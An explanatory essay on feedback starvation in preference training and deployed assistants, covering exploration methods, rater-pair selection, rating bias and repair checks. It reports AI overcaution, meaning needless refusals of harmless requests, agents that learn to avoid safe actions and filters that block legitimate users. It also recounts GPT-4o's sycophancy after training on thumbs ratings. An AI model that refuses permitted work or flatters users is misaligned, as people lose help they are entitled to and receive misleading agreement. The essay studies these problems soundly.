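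The result depends on λ, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model (see the section on declared priors). Suppose an unusual answer is worth 1 point more than the usual one. The best achievable model then multiplies the starting odds of the unusual answer by e^(1/λ). With λ = 0.2, that factor is about 148, so an answer that starts at odds of 1 to 148 should appear half the time after training. The same holds for starting odds of 1 to 22,000 with λ = 0.1, and 1 to 485 million with λ = 0.05.

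A passive learner has to wait for such an answer to turn up by chance. Until then, it compares the usual answer with itself and learns nothing. Weakening the penalty makes much rarer answers worth finding, so each halving of the penalty's weight λ squares the wait, even though no particular answer becomes harder to find.

Xie and colleagues prove that for any λ below about 0.087, online DPO can fail in this way on a problem with just two possible answers. With a probability that doesn't shrink as λ falls, every model it produces in the first ½e^(1/(8λ)) rounds scores at least 1/8 below the best achievable model. This period lasts about 260 rounds for λ = 0.02, 134,000 for λ = 0.01 and 36 billion for λ = 0.005.

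These values are realistic. Li and Yan (2025) note in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that the best setting for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, was around 0.01 to 0.02. However, the effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the rewards, and the theorem describes a worst case. If the starting model already writes good answers fairly often, passive sampling will find them.

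### Which pairs to show raters

When labels are scarce, they should go to pairs of answers for which the reward model hasn't yet learned what people prefer. An ordinary reward model gives little help in finding these pairs. If it predicts a 50% chance that people will prefer the first answer, either people are evenly split or the model hasn't learned which answer they prefer.

Asghari and colleagues separate these cases by adding 100 small variants to the reward model. Each variant adjusts the basic score using one network with fixed random weights and another trained on the comparisons. The variants tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ elsewhere. They add well under 5% to the model's size.

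For each prompt, the language model writes 16 answers, which make 120 possible pairs. Each of the 100 variants predicts the probability that a rater will prefer one answer to the other, and the system picks the pair whose predictions have the highest variance. If all the variants predict 50%, the variance is 0 and the pair isn't worth labeling. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16 and a rater's choice would be informative.

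In one of the paper's examples, a prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The most informative pair is "positive" and "Neutral", because a rater's choice between them shows which reading people accept.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) had already tested several ways of choosing two answers out of 100, but updated only the reward model. The best method was double Thompson sampling, which draws two random versions of the reward model and takes the answer each scores highest. It needed fewer labels than picking the most uncertain pair, possibly because picking by uncertainty can waste labels on answers already known to be poor. The 2026 system nevertheless picks the most uncertain pair, and its experiments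 don't include double Thompson sampling. The waste may matter less in that system because its language model also improves during training, so fewer of its 16 answers should be poor.

Either method can choose only among the answers the model has written. Suppose the model writes the preferred kind of answer once in 10,000 attempts. Over 20,000 prompts, passive sampling with two answers each would produce it about 4 times, while sampling 16 answers each would produce it about 32 times. Sampling more answers helps, but it doesn't remove the problem that Xie and colleagues describe. The DeepMind system also chooses each token, or piece of text, from the five that the model rates most likely. An answer that needs a less likely token can't appear until training changes the model.

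A team can cover part of this gap by reserving some labels for neglected answers, which it can get, for example, by instructing the model to write them or asking a person to. For the office assistant, these would be drafts for the messages where it now waits. If the team splits 5% of 20,000 labels among 20 kinds of neglected answer, each kind gets 50 comparisons. The standard error of each preference rate is then about 7 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a 70% preference from an even split.

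### Fewer than 20,000 labels instead of 200,000

Asghari and colleagues measured progress by how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. Online training with uncertainty-guided pairs needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training with 200,000. Online training with randomly chosen pairs also did much better than offline training, so not all of the gain comes from choosing better pairs.

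The researchers simulated all the raters in these experiments with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It scored both answers, used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the scores into the probability of choosing each one, and drew a choice at random using those probabilities. Because the reward model was much larger than the model being trained, its preferences were too complex for the smaller model to represent easily, which makes the test harder and more realistic.

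But the same simulator also judged the final answers, so the experiment measures how fast each method learns the simulator's preferences. Real raters disagree with one another, get tired and interpret instructions differently. The tenfold gain is good evidence that the choice of comparisons matters, but a team can't assume it will save 90% of its own labelling budget.

The paper also projects a 1,000-fold gain, in which a million labels would do the work of a billion. The researchers got this figure by fitting a curve to each method's win rate,

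win rate = 1 − 0.5(*n*/*a*)^(−*b*),

where *n* is the number of labels and *a* and *b* are fitted constants. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, it has to multiply by about 2.3 every time the number of labels doubles. The offline curve also has to hold up to a billion labels, which is 5,000 times the number of training prompts in the experiment.

### Why earlier online methods collapsed

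Online training had a known problem that partly offset its advantages. In the DeepMind experiments, models trained with earlier online methods improved for a while and then "tanked", losing much of what they had gained. Restoring a version saved before the drop, or slowing the training to delay it, gave worse final results than the new method.

Asghari and colleagues solve this by adding a small positive number, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to each answer's training signal. Without the nudge, the signal is the predicted probability that the answer beats the other one in its pair, minus one half. If the first answer has a 70% chance of winning, the signals are +0.2 and −0.2, so training makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. A nudge of 0.05 changes the signals to +0.25 and −0.15, so training encourages good answers more strongly than it discourages bad ones.

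With this change, performance kept improving without a lower learning rate. The paper doesn't establish why earlier methods collapse or why the nudge helps. The simulator answered every query, and no experiment connects the collapse to answers the model had stopped writing, so there is no good reason to call the collapse feedback starvation.

### Rewarding unfamiliar answers

The other main approach to exploration changes what the language model writes by adding a bonus for unfamiliar answers to its training objective. Xie and colleagues' method, XPO, compares an answer from the current model with one from the starting model, and slightly discourages the current model from repeating the starting model's answers. They prove that XPO can find a nearly optimal model even if the starting model rarely writes good answers. In a preliminary experiment, XPO needed less data than methods without the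 bonus.

Li and Yan later showed that a bonus can fail too. They analyse a related method, VPO, on a problem with three answers, one worth 1 point and two worth nothing. The starting model writes each a third of the time, so there is a 4/9 chance that the first comparison leaves out the good answer. VPO measures uncertainty about each answer relative to a baseline. If the baseline is the good answer and the first comparison left it out, it remains uncertain how the two poor answers compare with it, and the bonus makes both of them more likely. The next comparison is then between the two poor answers again, which doesn't reduce that uncertainty. Li and Yan prove that there is at least a 16% chance that the bonus keeps the good answer out of comparisons for a number of rounds that grows exponentially as λ falls.

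Always comparing new answers with the starting model's answers can also fail. Once the current model is much better, its answers nearly always win, and these wins don't show which of two good answers is better. Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the newest model with one from the model just before it. They prove that this avoids the exponential delay in a simplified setting without prompts.

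Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, found another flaw. They prove that with the usual penalty, one common type of bonus doesn't affect which models training can produce, and that with several other penalties it pulls the model back towards its starting behaviour. They call this "conservative", meaning that the model stays close to where it began, not that it refuses requests. Their bonus gives more weight to answers that the starting model rarely writes.

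A current alternative bases the bonus on past comparisons. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to describing feedback starvation in RLHF. It notes that a model may quickly stop producing behaviour that looked poor on sparse feedback, and that a mistaken judgement may then go uncorrected for many rounds. Its method, DEPO, represents each pair of answers with 512 numbers taken from the language model's internal state, and tracks which differences raters have already compared. In the simplest case, where each comparison concerns a single feature, the bonus for that feature is proportional to 1/√(1 + *n*) after *n* comparisons, so a feature with 99 comparisons gets a tenth of the bonus of one with none.

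After three rounds of training on general prompts, DEPO had a win rate of 92.8%, compared with 91.2% for online DPO and 91.6% for XPO. On a programming test, it solved 62.5% of easy problems and 18.8% of medium ones, while DPO solved 57.6% and 14.5%. Its comparisons also covered a wider range of differences between answers, as intended. Doubling the weight of the exploration bonus lowered the win rate to 89.6%, so more exploration wasn't always better. Another reward model supplied the labels for the general prompts, and automatic tests did so for the programs, so these results don't come from human raters either.

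These gains can't be compared directly with the tenfold reduction in labels. DEPO reports how much quality improves with the same amount of training, while the DeepMind paper reports how many labels a method needs to reach the same quality. When quality rises slowly with more labels, matching even a small improvement can take many more labels.

### How a learning agent becomes overcautious

In most of these cases the model misses a better answer and keeps giving an ordinary one. An agent that learns what is dangerous can instead become too cautious to act. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) studied agents in simulated movement and driving tasks. Each agent was given the scoring rule for its task but had to learn from an evaluator's labels which situations were unsafe. It was then trained to score well while keeping the predicted danger below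 a limit.

Chirra and colleagues tested different sizes for the buffer that stored the agent's labels. When it held only 100,000 steps, or about two rounds of data collection, the agent became overly conservative. They suggest that discarding old labels makes the agent forget what it learned about danger, so its estimates get worse. The agent would then avoid situations whose danger it overestimates, so it would get no labels to correct those errors. This is the hot stove effect, with a learned estimate of danger instead of reward.

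The explanation is a hypothesis, and the test doesn't separate its two parts. The researchers could have separated them by sending an agent with a small buffer back into some of the situations it avoided. If the agent then became less cautious, avoidance would have been part of the cause. In addition, the evaluator was a script that knew the true dangers and never made mistakes.

The same paper shows that a labelling rule can cause excess caution even without feedback starvation. To save effort, the evaluator could give a whole stretch of behaviour one label, but had to call it unsafe if any moment in it was unsafe. The learner then applied that label to every moment in the stretch, so safe moments could be labelled unsafe too.

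Suppose raters judge an assistant's actions in blocks of 20, and each action independently has a 5% chance of being unsafe. The chance that the other 19 actions in a harmless action's block are all safe is 0.95¹⁹, or 38%. Harmless actions therefore appear in unsafe blocks 62% of the time, and the learner classifies them as unsafe. With blocks of five, the chance that the other actions are all safe rises to 81%, and the learner classifies harmless actions correctly. More labels on blocks of 20 wouldn't fix the error if 5% of actions were still unsafe.

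Chirra and colleagues prove that this kind of error always leads to overestimates of danger. The only sure way to eliminate it is to label each moment separately, which takes more work. In a task where the overestimate was large, the agent earned an average of 9.4 points, compared with 14.3 for the best run of an agent that knew the true dangers. Raising the limit on permitted danger improved the agent's score, but raising the limit too far would remove the guarantee of safety.

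Starvation can also preserve errors that a labelling rule creates. If the assistant's unsafe actions fell from 5% to 2%, a harmless action in a block of 20 would have only safe neighbours 68% of the time, so new labels would mostly mark it safe. But an assistant that has already learned to avoid the action won't collect those labels, so the error will remain.

Choosing queries well doesn't provide labels for situations that the agent avoids. Chirra and colleagues' system asks for labels when the agent's behaviour includes enough situations the system hasn't asked about before. This worked better than the other query methods they tried, but the system can still ask only about what the agent has done.

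### Needless refusal in language models

The most familiar form of excess caution in language models is refusing a harmless request. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models with publicly available weights and used other language models to classify the responses. The table gives their results for five models on OR-Bench, a set of prompts that includes harmless requests that sound dangerous.

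| Model | Harmless requests refused | Unsafe answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (*r* = −0.03). Qwen did well on both and Airavata did badly on both, so safety doesn't have to come with needless refusal. These are mostly small, older models, but OpenAI similarly reports that its much newer GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones.

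Starvation could produce needless refusals. Suppose a model refuses a certain kind of harmless request 99% of the time. If training samples two responses per request, only about 2% of pairs contain both a refusal and an answer, and labels on the other pairs provide almost no information about whether people prefer refusals or answers. Sampling 16 responses raises the chance of getting both to about 15%. If the model refuses 99.9% of the time, these chances fall to 0.2% and 1.6%. A model that has nearly stopped answering such requests will therefore get few labels that could change its behaviour.

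The measurements of refusal don't test this explanation, and several findings suggest other causes. Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal rates were more similar within a family of models than between families, which they attribute to developers' training objectives. But the comparison covers few generations, and the difference between families wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). Starvation could also explain the similarity if developers reuse old preference data from one generation to the next. Particular words seem to trigger some refusals. For example, Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a person who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a response might seem discriminatory.

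Other refusals come from deliberate policy. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 biology prompts and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Some prompts concerned dangerous toxins and pathogens, so many of the refusals may be justified. The company that made a model strongly predicted whether it would refuse. Of the refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% cited safety policy, and changing the general instructions moved those models' refusal rates by at most 6.7 percentage points, compared with 27 to 87 points for the other models tested. Weidener and colleagues think a small set of standard refusals explains this better than case-by-case judgment.

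Anthropic said it chose a wider safety margin for the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5.1, and that the filters would continue to block some harmless uses. Collecting more preference labels for the language model wouldn't change what a separate filter blocks.

A developer can test which explanation applies to a given model by taking a random sample of harmless requests that the model refuses, obtaining a good answer to each, and asking raters to choose between the answer and the refusal. If raters prefer the answers, and training on their choices reduces refusals on similar requests, missing comparisons were probably part of the problem. If raters prefer the refusals because their instructions tell them to, the instructions need to change. If raters prefer the answers but the refusals continue after training, the developer should look for a filter or another training objective that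 overrides the labels.

### What paid raters can't replace

Exploration is much safer with paid raters than with users, because a company can show raters a draft that would have driven a customer away. That makes raters the natural people to ask about answers a model has stopped giving. But a rater judging someone else's request doesn't need the answer, and may treat a polite refusal as a small fault, even though a user who needed the answer might take the question elsewhere.

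Such departures can make a filter look better than it is. Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions with Claude Fable 5 never fell back on an older model, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the company Vals AI. Both can be true, because most people ask about other things. But if biologists gave up on the model, the share of sessions without a fallback would rise even though the filter hadn't improved.

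OpenAI described its approach to GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards as starting conservatively and improving with real-world use. This works only if wrongly blocked users continue to provide evidence. OpenAI let them retry a blocked request on a less capable model, which keeps some of them from leaving and records that they still wanted an answer. User ratings after release can add to this evidence, but people who have stopped asking won't appear in the retries or the ratings. To learn about them, a company has to review a sample of blocked requests before those people stop sending them.

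## Detecting a starved system and restoring its feedback

Few people rate an AI system's work even when nothing is wrong. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from Cider Chat, a coding assistant used by Google's developers. The 372 regular users in the sample clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) found that users rated fewer than 2% of the reports produced by Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI.

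A low rate is therefore not in itself a sign of starvation. Operators have to look for a fall over time or a gap between groups, and both are hard to detect when rates are low. If users normally rate 0.6% of interactions, an operator needs about 7,800 interactions before a change and 7,800 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate has halved. One person who gets 20 messages a day would take more than a year to supply each set of 7,800, while 56 such people would take a week, so operators can check groups of users for silence long before they can check any one user.

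### Four checks

The checks below start with those that need only existing logs and end with one that needs people's time.

An operator should begin with ratings per interaction, split by action and by when users joined. The number of ratings an action gets is

ratings = opportunities × share attempted × share rated.

Suppose the office assistant drafts replies to 500 of 1,000 messages and the user rates 2% of the drafts, which gives 10 ratings. If the number of ratings falls to 1, the assistant may be drafting only 50 replies, or it may still be drafting 500 while the user rates only 0.2% of them. The two problems need different repairs. To tell them apart, the system has to log the messages for which it could have drafted a reply but didn't.

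The operator should split users by joining date because newcomers can hide a decline. If people rate often in their first month and rarely afterwards, a growing service can keep a steady average number of ratings per user even when nearly all its long-standing users rarely rate. Some decline is normal, as the thermostat owners showed, so each group should be compared with earlier groups at the same time after joining. The operator should also divide each group's ratings by its original number of members, so that people who have left still count.

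The next check is for actions the system no longer tries. For each one, the log should include the date of the last attempt, the number of ratings behind the current estimate, and the probability that the action is better than whatever replaced it. After one unwelcome draft, an assistant with a flat prior still gives drafting a 25% chance of being the better choice. After 100 drafts, of which the user welcomed 30, that chance is below 1 in 10,000. An assistant that has stopped drafting should therefore try again in the first case but not in the second.

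The third check compares how often people return after a failure and after a success. It needs a sign of failure that doesn't depend on ratings. Haddad and colleagues used clicks on links to papers as their main sign of success, because clicks predicted return visits better than thumbs ratings did. For the office assistant, a failure could be a draft that the user deleted or completely rewrote. Detecting a drop in the return rate from 60% to 55% takes about 1,500 users in each group.

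The operator also has to decide what counts as returning. Haddad and colleagues state that about 40% of Asta's users made at least two queries, but elsewhere that repeat users outnumber one-time users two to one. Those figures can't both describe the same group. Return rates may also differ for other reasons, since people with harder tasks may both fail more and leave sooner. If the system already explores by choosing some actions at random, the operator can avoid this problem by comparing users according to the actions they were randomly given.

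Finally, someone should rate a small random sample of all the opportunities, whether or not the user already rated them. With 200 items and a true welcome rate of 70%, the estimate will usually fall within about 6 percentage points of the truth. The sample should include messages where the assistant waited. For these, the assistant can write the draft it would have sent and show it only to the rater, which provides evidence about an action the assistant has stopped taking. It is best to ask the user directly, because a stranger needs permission to read the messages and may not know what the user wanted.

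A language model may miss the errors that an operator needs people to point out, which is a reason for caution about using one to rate the sample, even though it would be cheaper. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise flawed answers with and without seeing the user's complaint. They then picked out the cases where only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the problem, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better. On complaints from real conversations, Gemini chose the corrected answer in only 34% of cases when a large model had written the revisions, and in 54% when a small one had.

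### When unwelcome drafts get more ratings

Suppose the user welcomes 70% of drafts but is κ times as likely to rate an unwelcome draft as a welcome one. The share of ratings that are good is then

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3κ),

which falls to one half when κ reaches 7/3, or about 2.3. An assistant that takes ratings at face value sees its lead rise or fall by one with each rating, so the earlier gambler's-ruin argument still applies. With a flat prior, the chance of stopping for good is 3κ/7 until it reaches 100%. With three imaginary successes, it is the fourth power of that.

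| How many times as often the user rates unwelcome drafts | Good ratings | Chance of stopping, flat prior | Chance of stopping, Beta(4,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 43% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 61% | 64% | 17% |
| 2 | 54% | 86% | 54% |
| 7/3 or more | 50% or less | 100% | 100% |

If the ratio exceeds 7/3, the assistant is certain to drop an action that the user likes. Even a ratio of 2 removes most of the protection that an optimistic prior gave.

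Such ratios seem to be common. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) takes 2.5 as typical for commercial software and mentions industry surveys with ratios from 1.5 to 6, but doesn't cite them. In Cider Chat, about 7% of developers' messages expressed a negative reaction and 1% a positive one. This gap is partly because people need to correct a bad answer to get a better one, but gain nothing by praising a good one.

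Product design can add to the imbalance. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) covers 40 products with AI features. Eight had no way to give feedback. The others almost always asked for negative feedback, but asked for positive feedback less often or in less detail.

An operator who knows κ can correct for the imbalance by dividing the number of bad ratings by it. In the earlier example, 1,000 drafts brought 14 good ratings and 18 bad ones from a user who rated unwelcome drafts three times as often as welcome ones. Dividing the bad ratings by 3 leaves 6, and 14 out of 20 is the true 70%. A rough value of κ also helps. Assuming 2.5 gives 66% and assuming 6 gives 82%, both closer to 70% than the uncorrected 44%.

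### Why ratings alone can't settle it

Nobody can work out κ from the ratings themselves. Morandi and Viswanathan explain this as a problem of two equations with three unknowns. The operator observes how many good ratings and how many bad ratings arrive. The unknowns are the share of good answers, the rate at which people rate good answers, and the rate at which they rate bad ones. All three of these accounts predict 14 good and 18 bad ratings per 1,000 drafts:

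| Drafts the user welcomes | Welcome drafts rated | Unwelcome drafts rated |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| 44% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 30% | 4.7% | 2.6% |

Morandi and Viswanathan resolve the ambiguity by setting priors on people's rating habits. They assume that people rate about 7% of good answers and rate bad ones about 2.5 times as often, with wide margins around both figures, but they assume little about quality itself. They tested the idea on UltraFeedback, a public data set in which GPT-4 scored four answers to each prompt. They counted scores of 7 or more out of 10 as good, which made 62% of the answers good, then hid the scores and simulated users who rated bad answers more often. The table gives the error in the estimated share of good answers, in percentage points.

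| Highest ratio in any topic | Answers rated | Error of the plain average | Error with stated priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 10% | 18.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 17% | 36.3 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 22% | 43.0 | 12.9 |

The paper's summary gives the plain average's error as 25 to 43 points, but the errors in its results go as low as 2.5 points. When people rated good and bad answers equally often, the priors made the estimate worse because they corrected for a bias that wasn't there. At a ratio of up to 10, models with more flexible structure but only vague priors were still off by 22 to 33 points, so the improvement came from the stated rating habits.

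The test was also easier than real use. The simulated users rated between 2% and 12% of good answers, depending on the topic, and the midpoint of that range is 7%, the same rate the prior assumes. They also gave far more ratings than real users do. At Cider Chat's rate, the roughly 10,000 answers in the test would have received about 60 ratings, or 3 or 4 per topic. Even with plentiful ratings, the model's 95% intervals were typically 40 points wide. They contained the true value in all 50 repeated simulations, but an interval from 38% to 72% is too wide to tell whether an assistant should draft or wait.

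An operator also needs a source for the stated rates. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest estimating them from a dashboard by assuming that half of all answers are good. If 5% of interactions get a thumbs up and 10% get a thumbs down, this implies that users rate 10% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, a ratio of 2. But if the operator then uses those rates to estimate the share of good answers, the result is 5% divided by 10%, which is the 50% assumed at the start. The wide margins allow for other estimates, but the ratings provide almost no evidence for choosing between them.

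Having outside raters judge a random sample of drafts avoids this circularity. If they find that about 70% are welcome, then 14 good ratings from 700 welcome drafts is a rating rate of 2%, and 18 bad ratings from 300 unwelcome drafts is a rate of 6%. The second rate is three times the first, but allowing for the error in a sample of 200, the ratio is between about 2.3 and 4.1.

Once the operator has these rates, it can use ordinary ratings to track later changes. Ten good and 30 bad ratings in the next 1,000 drafts would imply 10/0.02 = 500 welcome drafts and 30/0.06 = 500 unwelcome ones, so quality has fallen. Seven good and 9 bad ratings would imply 350 welcome and 150 unwelcome drafts, only half of the 1,000 sent, so people must have changed how often they rate. This check can reveal that users are rating less often even when the balance of good and bad ratings stays the same.

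### Which repair to make first

The right repair depends on which part of the loop has failed.

| What the checks find | Likely problem | First repair |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings are worse than the random sample | Selective response | Correct the count, using rates from the sample |
| Attempts are steady but fewer of them get ratings | Users have stopped rating | Make rating easier, or use other signals |
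| The system has stopped trying an action, on little evidence | The system has starved itself | Run a short retrial |
| Fewer people return after a failure | Disengagement | Ask people who left, and make failures less harmful before exploring more |
| Ratings are better than the random sample | Ratings reward something other than good work | Stop training on them until the operator knows why |

When several problems occur together, correcting the count should come first because it needs no cooperation from users. Restoring the flow of ratings should come next, before any retrial. If the user rates 2% of drafts, a retrial of ten drafts has only an 18% chance of getting even one rating, so the user would have to put up with the retrial and the assistant would probably learn nothing.

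### Easier ratings

Frik and colleagues inspected existing products, had 24 eBay staff assess the feedback tools in some of them, then built a prototype and tested it with 13 eBay users. Everyone noticed thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons placed below the AI's output. Some people missed thumbs that appeared on top of an image, and staff found them harder to discover in menus or when they appeared only on hovering. Users mostly preferred thumbs to both a plain text link and a five-star scale, which one user thought had too many levels.

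Many users didn't realise that the thumbs buttons could lead to a form for details, so those with a more serious problem to report sometimes looked elsewhere. A label such as "Give feedback" helped. Most users liked having a short list of common problems to pick from, and eight options seemed manageable. A thank-you message made several users think the company would take their feedback seriously, which matters because some doubted that anyone would read it.

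People also disagreed about whether the thumbs rated the text they had just received or the whole feature. In the office assistant, a thumbs down meant for one draft could count against drafting in general, and a complaint about drafting in general could count against a single draft. A question such as "Was this draft useful?" would avoid some of that confusion.

The eBay users got $50 each to report a problem that the researchers asked them to imagine. The test can therefore show what people notice and understand, but not how many more would rate an assistant in ordinary use. An operator can measure that by giving the new design to a random half of users. The operator should also compare who responds, because a form that brings in twice as many complaints and no extra praise would make selective response worse. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues,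 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that frequent requests for ratings can lower satisfaction. Asking about a random one in twenty drafts limits the burden on users and provides the unbiased sample that voluntary ratings lack.

### Signals in ordinary conversation

People often react to an answer in their next message without rating it. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the sentiment of each follow-up message to Cider Chat, after removing pasted error logs that the model tended to misclassify as anger. This produced a positive or negative signal on about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as thumbs ratings did. The labels matched human judgement in 75% of the cases checked.

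Users who sent more negative messages in the first four weeks were also less likely to use the assistant in the next four, but the correlation was only 0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. A third of the conversations contained a single message, so the method had no follow-up to classify and couldn't distinguish users who gave up after one bad answer from those who got what they needed.

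The revision experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested whether such reactions contain useful information. On real conversations, showing the user's feedback to the model raised the share of problems solved from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. The real gain is uncertain because a language model judged whether each problem was solved, and on real conversations its judgments matched a human's only weakly. The experiment tested whether feedback helps a model repair one answer, not whether training on feedback improves later answers.

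The researchers set aside about half of the feedback because it reflected personal wishes, such as wanting a recipe to be vegan. A company training one model for everybody has reason to do this, but the discarded half is more useful to an assistant learning one person's preferences.

Chang and colleagues recorded where 59 online workers looked and moved the mouse while reading. A model that used only the text was right 55% of the time about which of two answers a person preferred. Adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so even the better model's prediction is weak evidence. If people are evenly split between two answers and the model's errors are independent, it takes about 13 predictions to estimate the split as precisely as one reliable report of a person's preference would.

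### The cost to privacy

People choose to give ratings, but software can collect implicit signals without their knowledge. Chang and colleagues obtained consent, but they warn that their results could encourage companies to track mouse and eye movements without it. Their results also suggest that gaze, the most intrusive signal, is not worth collecting. Mouse data without gaze predicted preferences correctly 63% of the time. Language models trained on the predictions improved by an average of 0.35 points on a ten-point scale with mouse data alone, 0.19 with mouse and gaze, and 0.12 with text alone.

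Monitoring email also intrudes on people who never agreed to use the assistant, because the messages are partly theirs. An operator can reduce the intrusion by classifying reactions on the user's device and storing only the result, such as "draft to a client, rewritten". Users should be able to see this record and turn off the recording. Users who discover secret monitoring may change how they write or stop using the assistant, and the operator then loses both the implicit signals and the ratings.

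### One cheap, deliberate signal

Behaviour is also hard to interpret because people use it to steer software. A person interviewed for *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (2021) described picking the opposite of what a system recommended so that it would learn. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) argues that people's choices depend on their beliefs about the algorithm as well as their tastes. A recommender that treats a choice made to steer it as a sign of enjoyment will infer the wrong preferences.

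*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyses what happens if users get a separate way to object. In the model, a person decides deliberately whether to open something, but impulse determines how long they spend on it, and the algorithm is designed to maximise time spent. To apply this to the morning email summary, suppose a short list of urgent messages is worth 1 to the user and the long summary 0.8, but the user spends twice as long on the summary. Suppose also that most other users want the long summary, so the assistant sends it by default.

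Without a way to object, the user can change the assistant's mind only by leaving the summary unread, which gives up 0.8 each morning. Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only for users who plan more than

*r*_b / (*r*_b − *r*_a)

steps ahead, where *r*_b is the value of the better item and *r*_a that of the tempting one. Here, that is 1/0.2, or 5 mornings. A user who thinks less far ahead keeps reading the summary, and the assistant keeps sending it.

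Now add a "less like this" button that takes a little effort, worth 0.1. The user can press it and still read the summary almost half the time, so objecting no longer means giving up the summary altogether. The required horizon falls to

(*r*_b − (*r*_a/*L* − *c*)) / (*r*_b − *r*_a),

where *L* is how many times as long the user spends on the tempting item and *c* is the effort of pressing the button. In the example, this is (1 − 0.3)/0.2, or 3.5 mornings. A button that takes more effort helps less.

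This result is purely theoretical, and the model assumes that the algorithm already knows how each type of user behaves. A real assistant would first have to learn what a press of the button means. It is still reasonable to recommend that people be able to object to something without having to stop using it.

### Retrying what the system dropped

If the system has stopped trying an action, no rating tool will produce evidence about it, but an operator can schedule a short retrial with a fixed end. Suppose the office assistant sends five drafts, asks about each one, and resumes drafting if the user welcomes at least three. For a user who welcomes 70% of drafts, the retrial restores drafting 84% of the time. Running a second retrial some weeks later if the first fails reduces the overall chance that the assistant is still wrongly withholding drafts to 3%. A user who welcomes 30% loses the equivalent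 of one welcome draft per retrial, and has a 16% chance of getting drafts again until the ordinary rule stops them.

This calculation changes if unwelcome drafts can drive users away. If each one had a 5% chance of doing so, a five-draft retrial would lose about 7% of the users who like most drafts and 16% of those who dislike most of them. The assistant can lower this risk by first asking whether the user would like to try drafts again for a week, or by leaving the drafts in a folder instead of interrupting. It can also wait longer after each failed retrial, to limit how often it bothers people who have already given a clear answer.

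The best evidence for retrials is still Su and colleagues' test of reserved slots on a video service. It supports guaranteeing attempts in general, but it doesn't establish how many drafts a system should guarantee for one person.

Retrials work better if the system has kept its old feedback. An assistant needs the 14 good and 18 bad ratings, not just its running estimate of 44%, to correct that estimate once a random sample reveals that the user rates unwelcome drafts three times as often as welcome ones. Discarding old labels may also make a system overcautious, as Chirra and colleagues suspected of their agents.

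Old ratings go out of date, so many systems gradually reduce their weight. The rate should depend on how often ratings arrive. The router's half-life of about 230 requests is reasonable when every request produces a score. But if users rate 2% of drafts, 230 drafts bring fewer than five ratings, and the same half-life would discount the assistant's evidence almost as fast as it arrived. If the operator records which version of the model produced each draft, it can discount only the ratings of a model that has since changed. Privacy is a reason to store less data, but the operator can keep counts of reactions by type of draft, which take up little space, without keeping the emails.

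### When more feedback makes a system worse

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Because OpenAI made these changes together, the episode doesn't establish how much harm the new reward did on its own.

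OpenAI's tests before release had looked good. A small group of users seemed to like the new model, but that test also relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it shared the weakness of the new reward. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. It has since said it will block releases over such concerns even when the numbers look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

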